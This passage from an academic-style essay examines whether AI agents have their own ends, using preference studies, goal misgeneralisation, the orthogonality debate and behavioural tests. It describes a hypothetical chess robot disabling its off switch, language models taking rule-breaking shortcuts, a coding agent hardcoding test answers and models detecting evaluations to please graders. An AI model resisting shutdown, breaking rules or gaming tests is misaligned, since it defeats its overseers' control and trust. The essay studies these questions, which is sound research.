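Each agent either carried out projects over several rounds of the loop, investigated its own thought processes as if running a study, or wrote about its own nature. The behavior depended heavily on the model, and some models did the same thing in every run.

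These projects are in one respect better candidates for ends than the mine is, because the agents had no assigned objective that the projects could serve. But when a model takes up the same kind of activity every time it starts afresh, the simplest explanation is that training gave it a tendency to do so, just as training gave the CoinRun agent a tendency to run right. A regular pattern doesn't prove that there was no choice, though, since people have characteristic interests too.

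The setup probably contributed as well. The loop kept prompting the model for more output, and the most readily available subject was its own earlier output. A person left alone with a microphone and asked to keep talking may well end up talking about herself. To distinguish the model's habits from the effects of the prompt, researchers could reword the instructions, offer the model a way to stop, or fill its memory with other material. To test whether a model cared about its project, they could interrupt it with something else and see whether it went back, and what it would give up to do so.

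### Consistent preferences

Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, looked at what language models prefer. They described two outcomes at a time, asked a model which it preferred, and repeated this for many pairs. They then gave each outcome a bell curve of possible scores, with an average μ and a spread σ, and fitted the curves to the model's choices:

P(A over B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

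Φ converts the gap between the averages into a probability. If A's average is 1, B's is 0 and both spreads are 1, the model should pick A about 76 per cent of the time.

A single set of scores fitted the choices of larger, more capable models better than those of smaller ones. Some of the resulting preferences were alarming, such as a model valuing AI systems above people. Developers are unlikely to have wanted this, so the models' preferences were not simply copied from their developers' instructions.

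The results are good evidence that the models acquired a stable ranking in training, like those of Brown and Young's maze agents but over a far wider range of outcomes. They are weaker evidence that the models have ends, because a model gives up nothing by picking one description over another, and its answer doesn't show that it would do anything to bring that outcome about. The questions also forced a choice, and, as Wang argues, choices alone can't distinguish a model that finds two outcomes equally good from one that can't compare them. Although the prompt supplied the options and required an answer, it is unlikely to explain the whole pattern, because separate answers to many different questions fitted a single ranking.

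A consistent ranking also does not show that a model chose what to value. Someone could have consistent preferences that she absorbed from her parents and never questioned. Mazeika and colleagues changed a model's preferences by retraining it to match the views of a simulated citizens' assembly. Its political bias fell, including in situations that the training had not covered, but the researchers had decided what the model should prefer.

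## What winning a game shows about motivation

Some people infer that a program that plays games well must want something. Others infer that because it plays well without feelings, AI systems won't need feelings for anything else. Both arguments depend on what "selecting a goal" means.

### Two inferences from winning

The argument from winning to motives has three premises:

1. The agent wins a difficult game.
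2. No agent could win that game without selecting goals.
3. Anything that selects goals has motives, meaning things it pursues for their own sake.

If selecting goals means ranking subgoals, the second premise is plausible for long strategy games, though it isn't strictly true, because an agent with unlimited computing time could do just as well by choosing single actions. But the third premise then looks false. A car's navigation system ranks routes, and nobody concludes that it wants to reach the destination. If selecting goals means choosing a final end, the third premise is true by definition, but the second is false, since Stockfish beats the best human players without choosing whether to pursue a win. The argument also fails if selecting goals means choosing between standing goals, because a game with a single win condition doesn't require that.

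A less demanding definition of motivation would make the conclusion true but not very interesting. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, an essay on how training shapes AI systems, uses "motivation" for any pattern inside an AI that favours actions expected to bring about a certain result, such as wanting code to have a closing bracket after an opening one. The war-game agent is motivated in this sense to hold the mine, but any agent that plans would have motivations of this kind.

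The argument that emotion is unnecessary also has three premises:

1. A game program wins without emotion.
2. To win, it has to settle what to pursue.
3. Settling what to pursue outside games is the same kind of task.

Few people would dispute the first premise, and the second is true if settling what to pursue means ranking subgoals. The third is true of some tasks outside games, such as finding the cheapest delivery route, but it is doubtful for an agent with several needs and little time. On Simon's account, emotion has its role in that situation.

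Aha's unmanned submarine is better evidence for this argument than Stockfish is. It had two standing goals and broke off its survey when it detected sonar pings, and nobody supposes it was frightened. Simon might reply that the mechanism that interrupted the survey is what he meant by emotion. So whether the submarine did this without emotion depends on whether emotion is defined as a feeling or by its function.

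### How much a win counts as evidence

Winning might still make motives more probable, even if it can't prove them. Compare two hypotheses about an agent: that it has several ends, including some that nobody rewarded, or that it has only the one objective its engineers gave it. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating probabilities, determines how far an observation should move us:

Odds afterwards = odds beforehand × (chance of the observation if the agent has several ends ÷ chance of it if the agent has one objective)

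Suppose the initial probability that the agent has several ends is 0.10, or odds of 1 to 9. The figures in the table are invented for illustration.

| Observation | Chance if it has several ends | Chance if it has one objective | Probability of several ends afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| It wins | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.10 |
| It gives up a win for something unrewarded | 0.3 | 0.01 | 0.77 |
| The same, if training errors are common | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.25 |

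If agents with several goals and agents that only want to win both win nine games in ten, winning doesn't change the odds that an agent has several goals, even after a thousand wins. An agent with several goals might sometimes neglect the game. If such agents won only eight games in ten, each win would be slight evidence against an agent having several goals, and the first would lower the probability from 0.10 to 0.09.

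Very different agents can succeed equally often. *Position* (2026), a paper on testing AI behaviour, describes two coding agents that both pass every test. One has fixed the underlying bug, while the other has written in the right answers for the failing cases. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* notes that an AI could earn the highest reward in training because it wants reward, because it wants power later and needs to do well now to get it, or because it has a collection of smaller aims that happen to add up to high reward.

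When the motives predict the same behaviour, our conclusion depends on how likely we thought each one was beforehand. *The behavioral selection model* lists possible reasons to favour one motive over another, but they conflict. Simplicity may favour a single general motive, while speed may favour many local ones, because an agent can act on a local motive without working out how it serves a distant goal.

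Giving up a win is more informative. Suppose the war-game agent could take the enemy's last city, but spends its remaining turns planting forests, which earn it nothing, and the game ends in a draw. An agent that only wanted to win would hardly ever do this. With the figures in the second row, this observation multiplies the odds that the agent has several ends by 30, from 1:9 to 30:9, which is a probability of about 0.77. That probability would be the same if the agent had never chosen any of those ends.

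A training error could make the observation misleading. If safe cities were always next to forests in training, the agent may have learned to plant forests through goal misgeneralisation, as the CoinRun agent learned to run right. If errors like this would lead one in ten single-objective agents to plant forests, the probability rises only to 0.25. Watching a second game may not help much, because an agent with a faulty habit will probably show it in every game. Multiplying the odds by 30 again would raise the probability from 0.77 to 0.99, but that assumes the two observations are independent.

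The agent could also be mistaken about its situation. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, had a language model move to a goal square on a grid. They trained probes to read from the model's internal activity where it represented itself, the goal and the walls. On average, 57.9 per cent of the moves that were wrong on the real grid would have been right on the map the probes recovered. An observer who saw only the moves might have thought the model had stopped pursuing the goal.

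To check whether the forest-planting agent mistook forests for a way to win, researchers could look at its estimate of its chance of winning. That explanation would be plausible if the estimate stayed high while the agent planted, and less likely if the agent kept planting as the estimate fell. But such estimates don't always guide an agent's actions, and in CoinRun they didn't.

### Whether a better player would question its goal

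Some philosophers think that a sufficiently intelligent agent would start to question its goal. Müller and Cannon (2021) discuss this idea in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, in connection with a well-known argument that AI could wipe out humanity. One premise is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. The other, the *orthogonality thesis*, is that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal.

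Müller and Cannon argue that these premises are true only if "intelligence" means different things in each. The orthogonality thesis is true of *instrumental intelligence*, the ability to find good means to a given goal. An AI that escaped human control would need *general intelligence*, which in people includes the ability to reflect on and revise goals. If they are right, the argument has the same fault as the two inferences from winning.

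Müller and Cannon compare a foot soldier with a general. The soldier looks for good ways to carry out his orders, which define his problem. The general has to keep working out what the problem is as the battlefield changes, and may withdraw from a battle to win the war. Müller and Cannon call this moving between *frames*. People also do it in games, as when an adult playing chess with a child decides that winning isn't the point.

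They then imagine AlphaGo+++, a hugely improved version of the Go program AlphaGo. People who worry about such a system expect it to have thoughts like these:

- It can win by bribing its opponent, so it should rob a bank.
- It can't win if someone turns it off.
- It should kill all humans, because that would improve its chances.

Müller and Cannon ask why a Go-playing system that can think about banks and power switches wouldn't also think that winning by better play is more honourable than bribery, that it is responsible for its actions, or that some things matter more than winning at Go. Expecting it to have the first kind of thought but not the second seems arbitrary to them.

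In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, Häggström (2021) answers that "accessible" is ambiguous. A thought is *weakly accessible* to an AI if the AI can consider whether it is true, and *strongly accessible* if the AI can also conclude that it is true. A superintelligent Go player could consider any thought that people can. But greater intelligence makes it harder to conclude that the moon is made of green cheese, because that is false. If "better" means "leads to more wins at Go" for this player, then it is also false that keeping a promise is better than breaking it, other things being equal, so the player would understand the claim and reject it.

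He also relies on the argument, which Totschnig and Dennis reject, that an agent would judge any new goal by its current one and so keep the current one. For example, an AI that makes paper clips would have reason to switch to protecting ecosystems only if switching led to more paper clips. It would therefore give in to blackmail by a more powerful AI that threatened to destroy every paper clip if the first AI kept its goal and promised a huge number of them if it switched.

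Häggström's reply could fail if there are objective moral truths, any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and knowing them compels it to act on them. He doubts that all three are true but doesn't rule it out. Dung, in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, thinks that an AI might behave immorally even if they are. Some people can write excellent ethics papers without feeling any pull to behave well. Philosophers who hold that moral judgement always motivates usually say that such people aren't making genuine moral judgements. They can say the same of an AI that calls killing wrong and then kills everyone, but that doesn't make the AI any less likely to kill people.

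Häggström's argument about reflection is stronger than Müller and Cannon's. Even the example of the general supports him, because she changes her mind about battles but never about wanting to win the war. She is ranking subgoals at a higher level than the soldier. Müller and Cannon are right that she can do something a chess program can't, but an agent could become very good at moving between frames without ever revising a final goal. The adult who lets the child win has to care about the child's enjoyment as well as see that it matters to the child.

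Häggström's reply is weaker on whether a final goal can change at all. When a biologist asked why the paper-clip AI couldn't simply come to see that ecosystems matter more, he answered that if it did, its goal must always have been to make paper clips until something worthier came along. One could redescribe any change of heart this way, including that of the chess player who took up medicine. Häggström concedes some circularity in assuming that stable final goals are possible.

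The reply also depends on the AI having one clear standard for judging a new goal, which training doesn't always produce. Mini and colleagues' mouse was drawn both to cheese and to the corner of the maze. If a more capable agent started out with mixed goals like these and could reflect, it might have no single goal by which to reject a revision. So Müller and Cannon may be right that some intelligent agents would revise their ends, although they haven't shown that the changes would be for the better.

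Trained game agents support the view that skill and goals are independent. Dung points out that engineers can train an agent to excel at almost any reward, including pointless ones. In some video games, agents have learned to go round in circles collecting points. He infers that the reward determines the agent's final goal, using "goal" loosely to describe only patterns of behaviour. The CoinRun experiments count against that inference but strengthen his main point, because the CoinRun agent skilfully pursued the wrong goal.

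*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) objects that intelligence and values can't be fully separated, because what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive. That may be true of animals, but it doesn't seem true of a chess program, whose designers can make it play to lose by reversing how it scores positions.

### Why ranking subgoals can be dangerous

An agent can be dangerous without choosing its own ends. *The basic AI drives* (Omohundro, 2008) argued that advanced AI systems of any design would have certain tendencies unless they were explicitly counteracted. *Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013) later illustrated this with a chess robot whose only goal is to win as many games as possible against good players.

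The robot can't win any games after someone switches it off, so preventing this becomes a subgoal. Suppose it expects to play 10,000 more games and win half of them, and there is a 1 per cent chance that someone will switch it off before it starts. If it leaves the switch alone, it can expect 4,950 wins. If it spends the time of ten games disabling the switch, it can expect 4,995. It disables the switch because it expects more wins that way and nothing in its goal counts against doing so. The robot has compared two means by a single measure, as the war-game agent did with the mine and the outpost.

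Omohundro thinks a chess-playing robot would break into computers and rob banks, because computing power and money would help it win. He thinks it would also resist someone who tried to make it care about draughts as well as chess, because it would then play less chess. On this argument, a system could be dangerous partly because it won't revise its final goal.

Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, remarks that his nine-year-old nephew easily follows the logic of these drives. But the logic applies only to an agent that can represent off switches and act on them. *The fantasies around basic AI drives* (Responsible Intelligent Systems, 2018) objects that an algorithm for a specific problem has no meaning outside the set of possibilities its designers defined. This is a good reason not to fear Stockfish, which can consider only chess moves. It is less reassuring about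 an agent built on a language model, which may know a great deal about off switches and have tools that affect more than a game.

The robot's decision also depends on how many games it can expect to win. If trying to disable the switch raised the robot's chance of being unplugged from 1 to 5 per cent, it could expect only about 4,745 wins and would leave the switch alone. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) argues that the leading defences of claims like Omohundro's don't establish anything strong enough to support the case for existential risk. Omohundro's example shows that a harmless-looking goal can make harmful subgoals worthwhile, but not how often it will.

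*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested whether ten language models would break rules to finish assigned tasks. The models were given realistic office and computing tasks, each with an official procedure and a shortcut that usually broke the rules. They took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs, or 5.1 per cent, and two models never took it. Making the official procedure impossible raised the rate from 4 runs in 210 to 37 in 210, while telling the models that the task was critical made no difference. The rule-breaking was mild, and the study found no direct evidence of coherent plans against the users. Still, a model does not need an end of its own to take a forbidden shortcut, because the shortcut can serve the task it was assigned.

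Müller and Cannon conclude that highly capable instrumental AI could do great damage if people design or use it badly, even though they reject the standard argument about superintelligence.

### Tests that could tell the views apart

Two agents with different motives can behave identically until someone makes the motives conflict, as Højmark and colleagues did with o3.

One such test would set two standing goals against each other without giving them weights. Engineers could reward a war-game agent for holding mines in some training games and for protecting forests in others, then put it in a game where it can't do both. The sizes of the rewards might act as weights, so the engineers should also train copies of the agent with one reward ten times as large. If the agents' choices follow the sizes of the rewards, that favours the sceptic, because the engineers have in effect set how much each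 goal counts. But if the copies keep protecting forests whatever the reward sizes, on new maps and even when this puts them at a disadvantage, that favours the view that they have a priority nobody specified.

Training could have produced a game-playing agent's priorities by accident. There would be better evidence that the agent had chosen them if it resolved a hard choice by deliberating, as Wang describes, and kept its new priorities without retraining. If it changed its priorities only when it learned something new about the consequences, a sceptic could say that it was still working out how to achieve the same goal.

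The small-improvement test can show whether an agent compares its options on one scale. Suppose it picks the mine over the forest half the time, and picks a slightly richer mine over the original one 95 per cent of the time. If each option has a single score and all comparisons are equally noisy, the agent should also pick the richer mine over the forest about 95 per cent of the time. A figure near 50 per cent would instead be evidence that the agent can't compare the two on one scale, unless it was just much less certain about forests. Experimenters could check for this by having the agent choose between the forest and other options, and by improving the mine further. Neither result would show whether the agent had chosen an end, since people can choose ends that they are able to rank.

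Researchers could also test an agent's motivation by removing the reward. This would change nothing for an agent that has finished training, but engineers could make a program that searches ahead value every result at zero. If the program then had no preference among moves, that would support the sceptic's view that it had no ends beyond the score. If an agent could understand that the score no longer counted, and then took up something else and made sacrifices for it, that would support the view that it had other ends.

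What the agent does next could also show why it wanted the score. Højmark and colleagues point out that a model that seeks a grader's approval for some further purpose has no reason to keep seeking it once the grader can't affect that purpose. It might then pursue that purpose directly, while a model that wanted only approval would have no obvious alternative goal. But a language model may not believe an experimenter who says nobody is scoring it. Højmark and colleagues found models that recognised such set-ups as tests, including one that sided with users because it thought graders would reward that. This is one reason they changed the models' beliefs through training instead of putting the information in the prompt.

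Researchers can also make a subgoal useless and see whether the agent drops it. In Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues' experiment, when the rules allowed the shortcut but it no longer helped with the task, its use fell by 7.6 percentage points, from about 8 per cent to less than 1. This favours the view that the models took the shortcut as a means to completing the task.

Arghal and colleagues got a more mixed result. Their language model always collected a key when it needed one to open a door on the way to the goal. When they removed the door, it still collected the key in 17 per cent of runs. Another maze had two equally short routes, with a useless key on one of them, and the model picked up the key in 67.3 per cent of runs. Arghal and colleagues suspect it had learned to associate keys with progress in games. Its behaviour doesn't show that it wanted keys for their own sake, and it left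 the key alone in most runs without a door.

To distinguish a habit from a goal, researchers could block the agent's usual route to the key. If the agent kept walking into the barrier, it would probably be acting out of habit. If it found a new route, and accepted a longer journey or a lower score to reach the key, that would be stronger evidence of a goal. It may still be unclear what the goal is. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) raises the question of how to tell whether an agent is directed towards one goal or towards a more finely specified version of it. The agent might want this key, any key, or anything that looks like progress in a game, so researchers would also have to vary the objects and see which ones it would accept a longer journey or a lower score to get.
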